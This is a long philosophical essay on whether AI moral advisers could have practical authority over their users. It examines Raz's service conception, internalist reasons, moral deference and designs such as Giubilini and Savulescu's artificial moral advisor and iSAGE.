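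One of Darwall's counterexamples is a machine, an alarm clock that plays the recording "You must get out of bed now!" Its owner would do well to treat the recording as an order. But Darwall thinks that the owner has no pre-emptive reason to get up, and that nobody could blame the owner for failing to comply with the clock. He also thinks that hiring a person to stand by the bed and give the order would make no difference.

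Star and Delmas do not share the intuition. They imagine a man who hires a life coach to improve his discipline. If the coach orders him to get up at seven and he stays in bed, other people can criticise him as imprudent, even if they would not blame him. Star and Delmas suspect that we hesitate to grant experts authority over private matters because we rarely know what is best for another adult. They think a student ought to follow a teacher who knew exactly what was best for him, if he had good grounds for accepting that she knew, though she might often direct him to decide for himself. They also suggest that a reliable alarm clock could have authority.

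They have defended something weaker than a right to direct. Perhaps the coach's order does bind the man, in the sense that he has reason not to lie there reconsidering it, but it doesn't follow that he wrongs the coach by staying in bed. The authority that survives Darwall's objection is a binding reason to comply without anyone having a right to direct, and an AI could presumably supply that as well as a coach could.

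Darwall allows that Raz's condition is more plausible when the reasons at issue already involve accountability. The woman's promise to look after the children for a week in August gives her such a reason, because her sister can demand that she keep it. If a chatbot tells her to keep the promise and she takes the job, she wrongs her sister. On Darwall's view, the chatbot has no complaint of its own, because it has only told her correctly what her sister may demand.

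### Raz's reply

Raz replied to Darwall in 2010. He agreed that the expert has no practical authority over Darwall, but denied that she meets the normal justification condition. She is an authority on pensions, so if she says Darwall should choose a particular fund, he should believe her. Once he believes her, she no longer knows better than he does which fund to choose, and he gains nothing by also treating her opinion as an order.

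McBride finds two principles behind this reply. If the adviser and the subject know equally well what the subject should do in some matter, the adviser does not meet the normal justification condition there. And an adviser who knows better has authority only if the subject can know that the adviser knows better. Together, they seem to rule out authority for any AI that relies on expertise alone. If the user can tell that the AI knows better, she can take its word and will then know what to do as well as it does, so it no longer meets the normal justification condition. If she cannot tell, the AI fails the knowability condition. Star and Delmas notice a similar difficulty for Raz. If he requires subjects to know very little about an authority, it is implausible that it has any practical authority over them, but if he requires them to know a lot, it may have only theoretical authority.

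The reply works well for someone who lacks information and will act on it once she has it, but other people know what to do and still don't do it. The man in bed knows at seven o'clock that he should get up, so by McBride's first principle the coach cannot meet the condition. But Raz's condition compares how well people *conform* to their reasons, and this man conforms better when he treats the coach's word as an order. So there may still be room for authority over the weak-willed. The reply also has a stranger consequence. If Darwall stubbornly refused to believe the expert, she would still know better than he did and would meet the condition again, so she would have authority only over clients foolish enough not to believe her.

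McBride also points out that Raz reads the expert's directive as conditional. She tells Darwall which fund to choose *if* he is going to invest in one. To tell him outright to invest, she would need to know much more, presumably including what else he could do with the money. "Keep your promise" is unconditional, so a moral adviser needs this broader knowledge.

### Experts and practical authorities

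In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz had already considered the objection that meeting his conditions shows only that someone is fit to have authority, which he called the qualification objection. The best candidate for the headship of a school may be fit to run it, but she has no authority there until the governors appoint her. Hershovitz (2010), in *The Role of Authority*, argues similarly that being able to play a role does not by itself give anyone authority. A customer who cooks better than the chef does not get to give orders in the kitchen. He thinks we should ask instead whether we can justify the practices in which people hold roles such as chef, teacher and parent.

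Raz answered by contrasting experts with practical authorities. Someone who knows enough about pensions is an authority on them even if nobody appoints or consults her, but her advice doesn't change what people have reason to do. The fund she recommends was already the best one before she mentioned it. A practical authority does change what people have reason to do, most obviously by coordinating them. Until a legislator decides which side of the road people must drive on, neither side is the right one, but afterwards drivers have a reason to keep to the side she chose.

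She can coordinate drivers only if enough of them follow her. Drivers would not conform better to their reasons by obeying someone with an excellent traffic plan but no followers. So Raz can explain, without adding a condition, why being fit for the role is different from having it. Star and Delmas quote his earlier remark that there is "a strong case" for denying legitimacy to political authorities that have no actual power over people. Likewise, an AI that could in principle coordinate its users has no authority to do so while each of them expects the others to ignore it.

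McBride leaves readers to explain why the traffic rule escapes the principle about equal knowledge, since drivers who have heard the rule know as well as the legislator which side to drive on. The explanation seems to lie in another part of Raz's reply, where he says that an expert's instruction fails the condition if it merely reports what it would be good to do anyway. The pension fund would have been the right choice even if the expert had said nothing, whereas driving on the left is right partly because the legislator said so. Neither side was better before the legislator chose one, so the rule could not have been a correct opinion about which side was better.

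Raz also mentioned making indeterminate boundaries precise, which may be the service an AI could most easily provide to one person. A man who wants to drink less asks a chatbot for a limit, and it gives him two glasses, and none on weekdays. Nothing made two the right number beforehand, and three with an extra dry day might have worked as well. But he changes the limit every Friday when he sets it himself, and he finds it easier to keep to one he didn't set. The chatbot's answer gives him a new reason to stop at two, although the chatbot may have no information about alcohol that he lacks.

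The philosopher David Enoch thinks people often give one another new reasons by triggering a reason the other person already has in conditional form. When a grocer raises the price of milk, he gives his customers a reason to buy less, because they already had a reason to save money. Drivers likewise had a reason to keep to whichever side of the road the others would keep to. Enoch thinks commands and requests differ from price rises because the speaker intends to give the hearer a reason and intends the hearer to recognise this. An internalist can accept this account, as long as the conditional reason comes from the hearer's own motives. The chatbot's limit gives the man a reason because he already wanted to keep to some sensible limit, and it would give none to someone who was happy drinking as he pleased. So a power to trigger reasons is compatible with internalism, but grocers have that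 power too, and they have no right to direct their customers.

Estlund, who named the expert/boss fallacy, would ask what entitles the coordinator to be in charge. He thinks expertise would not give would-be philosopher kings a right to rule, whereas people often answer them by denying that anyone has the necessary expertise. Kenneth Einar Himma made a similar complaint in the title of a 2007 article, that being smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do. He rejected Raz's condition both as a justification for accepting someone as an authority and as a test of whether a state is legitimate. The complaint applies to coordinators as well as experts. If a passer-by grabs a megaphone and starts moving a crowd out of a burning station, everyone has a reason to go where he points, because the others are going there. Estlund and Himma could accept that reason while denying that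 the man has any right to give orders.

### What Adams requires of an authority

Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, tries to explain when someone has a right to be obeyed. A command demands deference, and Adams argues that both the demand and the deference need to be justified. A smoker can reply "Just who do you think you are?" to a stranger in the street who tells him to stop, even if the stranger is right about his lungs.

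Adams keeps a version of Raz's normal justification condition, which he calls precedence, and adds three more conditions. The subject must already have a duty important enough to defeat her right to decide for herself. The authority must understand and accept responsibility for its commands and their consequences. It must also be trustworthy enough given how vulnerable the subject becomes by deferring to it. Such trustworthiness requires competence and a commitment to the right reasons.

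Adams imagines you hiking with a friend who is a doctor. Far from any phone signal, you come across badly injured, unconscious hikers. You have a duty to help them, and your friend knows how to, accepts responsibility for directing you and means well. Adams concludes that you must do what she says, whatever you think. If she were mainly interested in studying hiking injuries, she would lose this authority. At most, you should then use your own judgement to examine her instructions and watch for misleading ones.

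On this view, the financial expert has no authority because Darwall has no duty to invest, and personal trainers and cooking instructors lack it for the same reason. Adams mentions reliable computers among the advisers that, critics worry, would have authority over us if Raz were right. But Adams's duty condition would not exclude a chatbot that advises on a promise, since the woman has a duty to her sister. That duty may not defeat her right to decide for herself, because Adams notes that some duties are too minor to do so and that people can fulfil others only by directing themselves.

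The chatbot would have more trouble accepting responsibility, unless its maker could do so instead. Adams does not require every official in an institution to meet his conditions personally. A government department can be trustworthy because of its rules, its expert staff and the checks on them, and it can delegate authority to a clerk. If the chatbot is like the clerk, the company that runs it would have to accept responsibility for what users do on the chatbot's instructions. A company whose terms of use disclaimed that responsibility would fail Adams's condition, and one that cared mainly about keeping its subscribers would resemble the doctor with the research interest. So AI moral authority could meet Adams's conditions as the authority of an organisation that accepts responsibility for its system's directives, but it would cover only users' serious duties.

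### Whether an AI can hold authority at all

Raz held that anything with authority in practice claims to have it legitimately, and must therefore be the kind of thing that could have it. Martin (2023), in *Raz's appeal to law's authority*, examines this argument as it applies to legal systems. Some of the conditions for being able to have authority are not moral. According to Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, Raz thought that an authority must be able to communicate its directives to the people concerned, who must be able to tell what the directives require without weighing the underlying reasons again. Rabanos and Spaić add that it must be able to issue directives. A chatbot seems to meet these conditions when it tells the man to stop at two glasses. It would not meet them all by telling the woman to do whatever is fair to her sister, because she would still have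 to work out what was fair, which was what she had asked.

It is harder to say whether an authority must be an agent with intentions. Many philosophers of law think that a text is law only if somebody intended to make law. Rabanos and Spaić argue, based on systems from the GPT-4 period, that chatbots have no intentions, but they think this need not prevent an AI from being a legal authority. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, adopted an act that ChatGPT had written from a 49-word prompt, and the councillor who wrote the prompt revealed this only afterwards. Rabanos and Spaić also imagine a tribe that finds a book of rules in the woods, votes to live by it and uses it to settle disputes. A member then discovers that the text was produced by a thousand cats jumping on typewriters and a man who kept whatever made sense. Rabanos and Spaić think the book can still be law because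 people use it as law.

Rabanos and Spaić ask what counts as law, and they leave aside whether anyone ought to obey it. In both their cases, people made the rules binding by adopting them. Adams would say that neither the cats nor ChatGPT commanded anything, since a command needs a speaker who intends to bind the hearer. So an AI that is not an agent may still write rules that bind people, but the authority behind the rules seems to belong to the council or the tribe.

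Whether the AI claims authority matters less. A chatbot that ends every answer with "it's your decision" is only advising, so its user has nothing to obey. But if its maker changed the phrase to "that's an order", its users would have no new duties.

Whether anyone is answerable matters more. For the AI to have authority, Darwall would require the user to be answerable to it for disobeying, while Adams would require the AI or its maker to be answerable for what it commands. Early in 2023 Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, used ChatGPT to help draft a bill on AI, and the bill stated that any errors were those of its human authors and not of the language model. Most people would presumably treat moral advice the same way. If the woman takes the August job because a chatbot told her to, her sister will want an explanation from her, or perhaps from the company that made the chatbot,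 but not from the chatbot itself.

### What a duty to obey could be

If every reason is internal, an AI's directives can give a user reasons only through something she already cares about. Her duty to obey may be just a pre-emptive reason, which she owes to nobody. Like the woman with 100 choices, she may serve her own aims best by following a reliable adviser without reopening each question. If she reopens one, she may let herself down, but she does not wrong the adviser. Adams would not object that she owes the duty to nobody, since he denies that subjects owe their deference to the authority itself. Darwall would not call this pre-emptive reason a duty, but Raz might well have, because Star and Delmas report that he equated imposing new duties on people with creating pre-emptive reasons for them.

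Mistaken directives cause a problem for this view. Authority would lose its value, as Adams says, if people obeyed only commands they judged to be good, so a directive must sometimes bind even when it is wrong. But on Williams's view, the man with the bottle of petrol would have no reason to drink it even if a generally reliable AI told him it was gin. By the same argument, the woman has no internal reason to carry out a directive that would in fact defeat her aims. An internalist can reply that she has a reason to keep to her policy of following the AI, since the policy serves her aims even counting the AI's mistakes. However, a single exception might not harm the policy. She may therefore have good reason to deliberate as if the AI's directives were binding without having a duty to follow each one.

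She might have a firmer duty if she had committed herself. Adams holds that consent can create a duty where none existed, as an employment contract does. According to Adams, Raz treated consent as secondary, and denied that it could give authority to anyone who did not otherwise meet his conditions. For an internalist, consent gives a person a reason if her motives include a disposition to keep her agreements.

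Star and Delmas compare two advisers who have collected the same accurate information about you. One is a coach you hired to do this, and the other is a stranger who did it without your knowledge and now gives you a life-changing directive. Many people would say that only the coach has authority, and the obvious explanation is that you made a contract with him. Star and Delmas think Raz can explain the difference without the contract, because you have good grounds for trusting the coach and normally none for trusting the stranger. We could test the two explanations by imagining that the stranger has impeccable references. If you would still owe him no obedience, the contract must matter. An AI that has profiled someone from years of her messages may be like the stranger with impeccable references, unless she set it up to direct her.

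It also matters whom she commits herself to. If she makes a promise only to herself, she can release herself from it, and it is unclear whether a chatbot can receive a promise. But the two sisters might agree to put their disagreement to a chatbot and abide by its answer. If it then told the woman to look after the children and she took the job anyway, her sister could hold her to their agreement as well as to the original promise. This duty survives Darwall's objection because her sister, though not the AI, has the standing to demand that she comply. Their agreement still could not give the chatbot unlimited power, since on Adams's view an adviser that told her to commit a murder would fail his conditions, whatever she had agreed to.

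Most users have probably made no such agreement and have no settled policy of following an AI. On Philippa Foot's view, an act can be wrong for someone who has no reason to avoid it, so users could have a duty to obey an AI without having a reason to. But that would not give the AI authority in Raz's sense, because authorities in his sense give their subjects reasons. A man who ignores a chatbot's good advice about his pension has not disobeyed anyone, though he may regret his choice later.

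## Marriage and medical treatment: choices people have reason to make themselves

People have reason to make some decisions themselves, even if someone else would decide more wisely. Under Raz's independence condition, no one else has authority over these decisions.

Raz thought people could accept an authority's rulings on the safety of medicines. Few people want to test medicines themselves, and their lives go no worse when an agency does it. He was more doubtful about letting an authority decide a patient's own course of treatment. Suppose a man has a slow-growing cancer and can choose surgery, radiotherapy or regular monitoring. An AI that had read his records and talked to him for months might predict better than he could which option he would be content with. He might still have reason to choose for himself, since he will live with the side effects or the worry.

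Raz thought that where custom leaves the choice of a spouse to the couple, they should make it themselves, however well someone else could judge the match. The condition about custom matters because, where families arrange marriages, a marriage can presumably be a good one of its kind even though the couple did not choose each other. If couples one day grew up expecting software to match them, they might have less reason than people have now to choose for themselves.

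Raz also mentioned children, who have to learn to make decisions. A girl who disobeys her father and spends her pocket money on a toy that soon breaks would have spent it better by obeying him, but she would have learned less about toys and money.

Raz gave two separate grounds for independence: practice builds an ability people will need later, and some goods exist only if people choose them for themselves. The first justifies only limited independence. The girl needs to make some choices of her own, including bad ones, but no particular choice is essential, so her father can still forbid her to cross the motorway. The second applies to marriage, where choosing is part of what makes the result valuable. Even if an AI assigned the man a more suitable wife than he would have found, he would lack a marriage he had chosen.

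Raz also remarked that we are not fully ourselves if agents, automata or superiors decide too much for us. We can easily overlook how much is decided for us in total if we apply his conditions to one matter at a time. If an AI qualified as an authority on a woman's diet, then on her spending, her friendships and her promises, each time because she had little to gain from deciding that matter herself, she could end up with almost nothing left to decide.

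But deciding is a burden, as Raz recognised, and this can count in favour of authority. The man with cancer may be too frightened to compare survival rates and may want somebody to tell him what to do. Raz admitted that in some cases there is no answer to whether deciding rightly or deciding for oneself matters more. An adviser would presumably lack authority in those cases, because the condition requires that acting on the right reasons be *more* important.

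### People who do not care to decide

If all reasons depend on a person's motives, then so does her reason to decide for herself. Suppose a second patient has the same cancer but no interest in choosing. His sister picks his clothes, his bank picks his investments, and he would gladly let an AI pick his treatment, his flat and his wife. If he deliberated soundly and imagined waking up after an operation he had never really considered, he might find that he minded. But if he still didn't mind, he may have no reason to make these choices himself.

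Even this man has internal reasons to make some decisions himself. The AI might become unavailable, or it might get worse, and he needs enough judgement to notice if it does. Being able to decide helps with almost any aim, so he has reason to keep that ability even if he doesn't value it for its own sake. He may also want things that he can get only by choosing. If he hopes to marry a woman who wants him to have chosen her himself, he cannot leave the choice to software, however little he enjoys choosing.

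The independence condition therefore keeps more of its force on the internalist reading than one might expect, but how much depends on the person. It also becomes hard to distinguish from the normal justification condition, because an AI that correctly weighed everything the man cares about would already have counted any interest he has in deciding for himself. If he has no such interest, a separate condition has nothing to protect.

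An internalist can accept this. Many people deliberately hand over large parts of their lives. A monk vows obedience to his abbot, and a patient tells her surgeon to do whatever he would do for his own mother. Insisting that they decide for themselves would impose a value they do not share, and would add to the patient's burdens when she is least able to cope. Raz's other conditions still protect both the monk and the patient.

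Alternatively, one could say that deciding for oneself is valuable for everyone and gives everyone a reason to do so, whatever they want. Raz could say this, since he thought value gives people reasons whether or not it moves them. The best argument for this view concerns people who have learned not to care about deciding for themselves. A woman whose family brought her up to obey her father and then her husband may find, however carefully she reflects, that she has no wish to decide anything important. The internalist reading protects her least, although she is just the kind of person we would want limits on authority to protect.

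But if independence can give her a reason that could never move her, it is hard to see why other people's suffering could not give a callous person one too, and the account would then no longer be internalist. Using Philippa Foot's separation of wrongness from reasons, one could instead say that it is wrong for anyone to run the woman's life, whether or not she has a reason to resist. However, the adviser's legitimacy would then depend on a moral claim that holds whatever she wants, which would raise the question of moral realism that the internalist version was meant to avoid.

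It therefore seems more consistent for an internalist to accept the result, though it is uncomfortable. An AI could have authority over nearly everything in the obedient woman's life, as long as it served what she did care about. The most an internalist can say is that few people would remain indifferent if they seriously tried to imagine living differently.

### Google Morals

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012), Howell imagined an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps answers questions about routes. It seems perfectly reasonable to follow the map but not the moral app, even if the app is always right. According to Rice University's *‘A natural fit’*, Howell no longer regards the app as just a thought experiment.

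Howell writes about moral deference, which means holding a moral belief because someone else holds it. Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, argue that we are suspicious of it because we think the other person is no better placed to know than we are. That may explain why we hesitate to defer to a neighbour, but it would not explain unease about an app that everyone knew to be reliable, which Howell thinks we would still feel.

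Gary, an imagined user of the app, wants to do the right thing but distrusts his own judgement, so he looks up every moral question and follows the app's answer. One might object that working out what is right is part of his job as a moral agent. Gary replies, "If that is my job, I hereby quit." Howell points out that we would not blame a physicist who resigned because she doubted her competence, but we do not excuse Gary so easily. An internalist may have to excuse him if nothing he cares about gives him a reason to deliberate.

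Howell thinks that people should often defer if they would otherwise do something impermissible, and he does not think Gary acts wrongly. He finds the fault in Gary's character, because Gary's beliefs about right and wrong have little connection with his feelings, motives or other beliefs. A man told by an expert that *Aida* is a great opera may believe it and still have no desire to listen to it. Somebody could likewise learn from the app that suffering is bad and be unmoved.

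This worry shrinks if reasons are internal. Howell distinguishes several kinds of deference. In empirical deference, a person relies on someone else's knowledge of ordinary facts, such as which animals can suffer. In derivative deference, she relies on someone else to apply her own values. She might ask her priest whether to lie when her parents ask if they were good parents, and he would weigh her belief in honesty against her belief in honouring them. In foundational deference, she adopts a value that does not follow from any she already had. Howell finds foundational deference the most troubling.

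An AI whose authority rested on internal reasons could not require foundational deference, because it could direct people only towards what their own motives support. Gary may be an exception, because his wish to do whatever is right might turn any moral truth into an internal reason for him. If moral truths are independent of our attitudes, a reliable app could give him values foreign to him. If there are no such truths, either nothing can satisfy his wish or "right" means something like what he would approve of after sound deliberation, in which case the app would be applying his own values.

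Howell thinks derivative deference still has drawbacks. The app's verdict would fit Gary's values and probably his feelings, but he would explain it badly and might not notice when it conflicted with something else he believed. Howell also does not think that denying objective moral truth would automatically explain what is wrong with using the app. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives a reason to agree with him. People who thought that there was no moral truth, and that no moral belief was better justified than another, ought to stop making moral judgements, but people who refuse to defer still want to make their own.

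Hills thinks that people who defer lack moral understanding, which consists of a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give one in her own words and draw conclusions about similar cases. The woman who has promised to look after her sister's children may know only that a chatbot told her to keep the promise. She may then not know what to do if her sister finds another sitter but would still quite like her to come. People develop these abilities through practice, so an adviser cannot simply pass them on.

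Moral understanding helps people judge correctly in new situations, so almost everyone has an internal reason to want it. Hills also thinks that it is necessary for morally worthy action, which means doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody told him it was right does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth. If reasons are internal, the shopkeeper has this further reason to seek understanding only if he cares about acting worthily, or could come to care by sound deliberation.

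Hills thinks some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do than to think for themselves. Similarly, a temperate person stops at one glass of wine, but someone who cannot stop at one should not try to imitate her. Hills quotes Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism and racism but bad at recognising them. Jones thinks Peter should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even though he could not see why. Peter is close to an ideal subject for the internalist service conception, because he already has the commitment and other people can apply it better than he can. A good enough AI might also have authority over him on what counts as sexist.

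Williams would probably have resisted this use of his theory. According to Hills, he found the idea of trusting moral testimony ridiculous. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, discusses Williams's example of a student who cannot follow his professor's argument for a moral conclusion but accepts it on the professor's authority. In one continuation Knutzen imagines, the student keeps thinking until he sees the point for himself. In the other, he still believes the conclusion years later only because the professor said so, which seems much worse. Nobody would mind if he relied on someone's word for that long about a factual matter, such as the mating habits of arctic foxes.

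Knutzen concludes that there is a presumption against moral deference, but that urgency can override it and it must be weighed against other good uses of a person's time. This position lies between two stronger ones. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills held that normal adults have strong reasons not to defer to moral experts. David Enoch argued that people have a duty to reduce their risk of doing wrong, and that this duty often requires them to defer.

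Enoch's argument is especially strong when a mistake would harm other people. A man who insists on choosing his own cancer treatment mostly puts himself at risk, but the woman who insists on working out for herself whether to break her promise may leave her sister with nobody to look after the children. The examples of marriage and medical treatment may therefore make independence look more important than it is in many moral decisions.

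### Advisers that inspire and advisers that command

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, apply the arguments about deference to artificial moral advisers. They contrast deference with inspiration: Sonja defers to Rahij if she takes his word that it is raining, but he inspires her if he points to the window and she looks for herself. An authority machine gives instructions for users to follow exactly, such as to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, while an inspiration machine might ask why someone would choose the pizza. A machine's wording alone does not determine which kind it is, because a user can treat a flat assertion as something to think about and a pointed question as an order.

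Inspiration also requires less trust. In another of their examples, Rahij jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her new paper. She knows he is joking, but she thinks back over her draft and finds a mistake. Likewise, a chatbot need not believe its output, or have any expertise, to help a user notice a reason. But the user must think the output worth considering, and most people would ignore Rahij's joke if he kept repeating it.

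The main objection to authority machines is moral deskilling, a term Landes and colleagues take from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. People who let a machine make their moral decisions may gradually lose the judgement and motivation they no longer exercise. They might act well while they had the machine, but if they lost it they would be no better than before they used it, and possibly worse.

Landes and colleagues support their claim about moral deskilling mostly by analogy, without measuring it. They cite Dahmani and Bohbot's 2020 study for the claim that people who constantly navigate by GPS lose the ability to find their own way. But they also mention professional Go players, who improved after observing AI programs play. The difference may be that the Go players still had to choose their own moves. A direct test of moral deskilling would give people who had used an adviser for months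 unfamiliar moral problems to solve without it.

As in the example of the 100 choices, if a user became worse at making her own decisions, her adviser would look better by comparison. Raz's point about practice counts against letting her lose that skill. If she will need her own judgement later, she has reason to keep making some decisions now and to put up with some mistakes.

Landes and colleagues also regard moral skills as valuable in themselves, because they are part of being human. This gives no internal reason to someone who does not care about having those skills. An argument they report from Fileva might appeal to more people. Fileva thinks each of us owes it to our community to use our own moral judgement, because a community that does this is more likely to find the truth and to notice when its moral authorities are wrong. Those who only defer are free-riding on everyone else's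 thinking, and even someone who places no value on their own independence may dislike doing that.

An adviser that only inspires has no practical authority, so AI developers who followed Landes and colleagues' recommendation would give up on moral authority for their systems. But the recommendation assumes that these advisers are meant to make people morally better. Landes and colleagues say explicitly that they are not asking whether users end up doing the right thing. If the woman has to answer the employer by nine tomorrow morning, her sister has more interest in her getting the answer right than in her moral growth. The woman could follow the chatbot's directive tonight and argue with it about promises the following week.

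## The artificial moral adviser that works from its user's own values

An adviser can give instructions without choosing the values behind them. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, proposed software that would accept its user's moral principles and work out what they require. In their first example, a man who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup, but he doesn't know what it is made of or what happens to the contents of the nearest bin. If he picks the wrong bin, he falls short of his own standard. An adviser could help him without correcting his values. Landes and colleagues classify this kind of software as an authority machine because its users would defer to its conclusions.

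### What the user enters and what the system computes

The user can enter a criterion, such as animal welfare. Since few people could write down a whole moral theory, the system could also ask the user what she would consider right in various circumstances, store her answers and derive rules from them. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic but is unsure what that involves could choose a version that a Catholic expert had helped program.

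Suppose a user wants to eat out and has told the adviser that she cares how farms treat animals. It collects information about nearby restaurants, including where they buy their meat, and recommends the one that best meets her criteria, perhaps with a ranked list of alternatives. If she also cares about the waiters' wages, it has to weigh them against the treatment of animals. For a strict utilitarian, it would consider only expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For most people, expected utility would be one consideration among several.

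Giubilini and Savulescu also wanted to help people who know what is right but fail to do it. They suggested connecting the adviser to sensors that monitor the user's body. One study had linked low blood glucose to aggression between spouses, so the adviser might suggest putting off a difficult conversation when the user's glucose is low.

The design adapts an idea of the philosopher Roderick Firth, who in 1952 explained moral statements by how an imagined "ideal observer" would react to them. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them at once. It is impartial, free of passion and consistent, but otherwise like a normal human being. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser is also consistent and free of passion, and it is impartial unless the user tells it to favour somebody.

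Giubilini and Savulescu dropped the omniscience of Firth's ideal observer. Firth was trying to define morality, so he could not say in advance which facts were morally relevant, and his observer had to know all of them. A working program has to select facts, and Giubilini and Savulescu let the user's values determine which are relevant. Different users would then get different advice, and every recommendation would depend on an unstated condition: you ought to go to this restaurant "if *these* are your principles". *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, which describes a more recent attempt to build such a system from several language models, treats this design as foundational.

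Giubilini and Savulescu would limit the user's control with "moral filters", which a panel of moral experts could choose, so that the system would not serve a psychopath as readily as a saint. For example, it might never advise anyone to kill or steal. They accept that stealing is sometimes right, perhaps to save someone from starvation, but they think such cases are rare enough for the adviser to remain useful. They reject moral relativism and hope that the adviser will eventually lead people towards more objective moral views. But they defend the filters on political grounds, arguing that societies already enforce rules against violence without first settling whether morality is objective.

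### How close this comes to authority

Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser is closer to the internalist service conception than the other AI moral advisers philosophers have proposed. It starts from the user's own values and is useful to her only if she acts on them better with it than without it. Raz's normal justification condition makes the same comparison. The adviser also does not depend on moral realism. Rodríguez-López and Rueda argue in *Artificial moral experts* (2023) that even human moral expertise need not consist in knowing objective moral truths, since we recognise experts in film criticism and genetic counselling partly because they reason well and justify their judgements. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser needs less than that, since much of what it knows better than its users is factual information about such things as farms, bins and wages.

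But a user may describe her motivational set, S, wrongly when she enters her values. Suppose a woman enters "buy free-range eggs" because she believes that free-range hens spend their days outdoors. One local farm meets the legal definition, but its hens hardly ever leave the shed. If the adviser applies her rule literally, it will send her to that farm, although she has no more reason to buy those eggs than Williams's man has to drink the petrol. The adviser would serve her reasons better if it asked why she wanted free-range eggs.

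The filters cause a different problem. If the system declines to discuss theft, it leaves the user's reasons as they were and has no authority on that subject. But if it removes the forbidden options without saying so and ranks the rest, it misleads the user about his own reasons. A father with a starving child might ask on Saturday how to feed her. The system recommends a food bank that opens on Monday, as though nothing he cared about favoured taking a loaf from a shop today. We may want the filter for the shopkeeper's sake, but then the advice serves the shopkeeper rather than the father, contrary to Raz's dependence thesis.

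The adviser also lacks a right to direct anyone, and Giubilini and Savulescu did not want it to have one. They expected users to argue with it. Someone who enters utilitarian principles may learn that they require him to give half his income to charity. He might decide to give a third, or conclude that he is not a utilitarian after all. They describe this as a move towards reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts his principles and his judgements about particular cases until they fit together. If the adviser had authority, its directive would pre-empt the cost to him as a reason against giving half. In practice, his reluctance shows that the principle he entered overstated what he cared about, so the adviser was never working from his S.

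He has no such reason to argue about the cup. He wants to recycle it, the adviser can identify the right bin, and he would gain nothing by reconsidering, so he may have a pre-emptive reason to follow its advice.

### Values that change after the user has entered them

In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) object that the proposal treats people's values as static. Someone who watches the video of George Floyd's murder may come to care far more about racial justice than she did when she set up her adviser. She could update her settings, but people seldom notice exactly when their values change, and by then she may already have acted on outdated advice.

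Liu and colleagues also doubt that there is a good time for users to enter their values. They draw on research that distinguishes two systems in the brain, one that attaches learned values directly to actions and one that estimates the results of actions. The influence of each system varies with the person's goals, the time available and the complexity of the task, so people can judge the same case differently on different occasions. Liu and colleagues argue that nobody is ever free enough of bias to enter her "true" values, because people partly construct their values as they need them. They consider this flexibility useful because people have to respond to new situations.

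The fixed filters would have similar problems. A filter against racial discrimination might block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses, and one against violence might stop the system from advising a bystander to tackle an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu expected few such exceptions, but Liu and colleagues reply that people's values conflict every day.

These objections count more against the questionnaire than against internalism. Williams never thought that S, a person's set of motivations, was static, and he did not require anyone to have a moment free of bias. He can also distinguish the woman whose values changed when she watched the video from someone who gives a harsher answer because she is hungry. An adviser should follow the change in values, but it may do better to tell the hungry woman to eat before she answers.

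Williams has more difficulty with cases in which two accurate descriptions of a situation lead the same person to different conclusions. Liu and colleagues say no objective standard makes one description better than the other. If so, the person may have a reason for each course of action, and there may be no fact about which reason is weightier. The adviser could not then help her conform *better* to her reasons. It is unclear how often this happens. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that moral judgements shift with framing, but people might still settle on one answer if they compared the framings.

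### An adviser trained on its user's life

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) accept much of this criticism, including criticism of the earlier design, although Savulescu worked on both. They propose further training a language model on material about one person. She would choose the material, which might include her reflections on ethical questions, social media posts, answers to questionnaires and conversations about dilemmas. The system, which they call iSAGE, could also draw on her calendar, email and bank records. It would infer her values from what she has written and done, and track how they change.

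iSAGE was only a design. Giubilini and colleagues cite a study in which language models judged people's preferences from descriptions of them, and were right more than 80 per cent of the time when the models were confident. But they acknowledge that nobody had tested such abilities in giving moral guidance.

Giubilini and colleagues imagine a user called Alex, who cares deeply about her family. She calls her parents every week and visits them every holiday, until she takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE could notice that her visits are getting rarer and suggest video calls before her next trips. It could also point out that career and success have become more important to her over the past year, compared with family and loyalty. The two messages reflect different interpretations of the same evidence. If she still values her family as much as ever, the missed visits are lapses,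 and the adviser should help her stop missing them. If her values have changed, she may have less reason to visit. Her calendar looks the same either way, and the paper sensibly leaves it to Alex to say whether this is how she wants to develop.

The advice has also changed. The 2017 adviser told a user what she ought to do if she held certain principles. iSAGE might tell her that someone who has made her past choices tends to put some values above others, and so would probably choose one option over another. This is a prediction, and an accurate prediction includes the user's mistakes. An accurate model would predict that the petrol drinker will pour from the bottle, and that the woman buying eggs will keep going back to the farm whose hens never go out. To tell them what they have reason to do, iSAGE would have to predict what they would choose if they knew the facts. Their past behaviour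 is weaker evidence of that than of what they will actually do.

Giubilini and colleagues foresee that such predictions could also affect the user. An environmentalist who learns that he has not lived up to his ideals might give up on them. The prediction could then become true because he heard it, and the adviser would look more accurate than it was.

### Whether an AI could fill the gaps in a person's values

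Even a well-trained personal model will often have to advise its user on a dilemma she has never faced. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) asks whether the model could work out the answer from what it has learned. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that there is a "relatively simple web of truth". If truths support one another in this way, an AI can in principle infer the ones missing from its training data and detect falsehoods that don't fit. For example, it can infer that Prague is east of Paris from the fact that Paris is west of Prague. Queloz calls a subject systematic if its truths are connected in this way.

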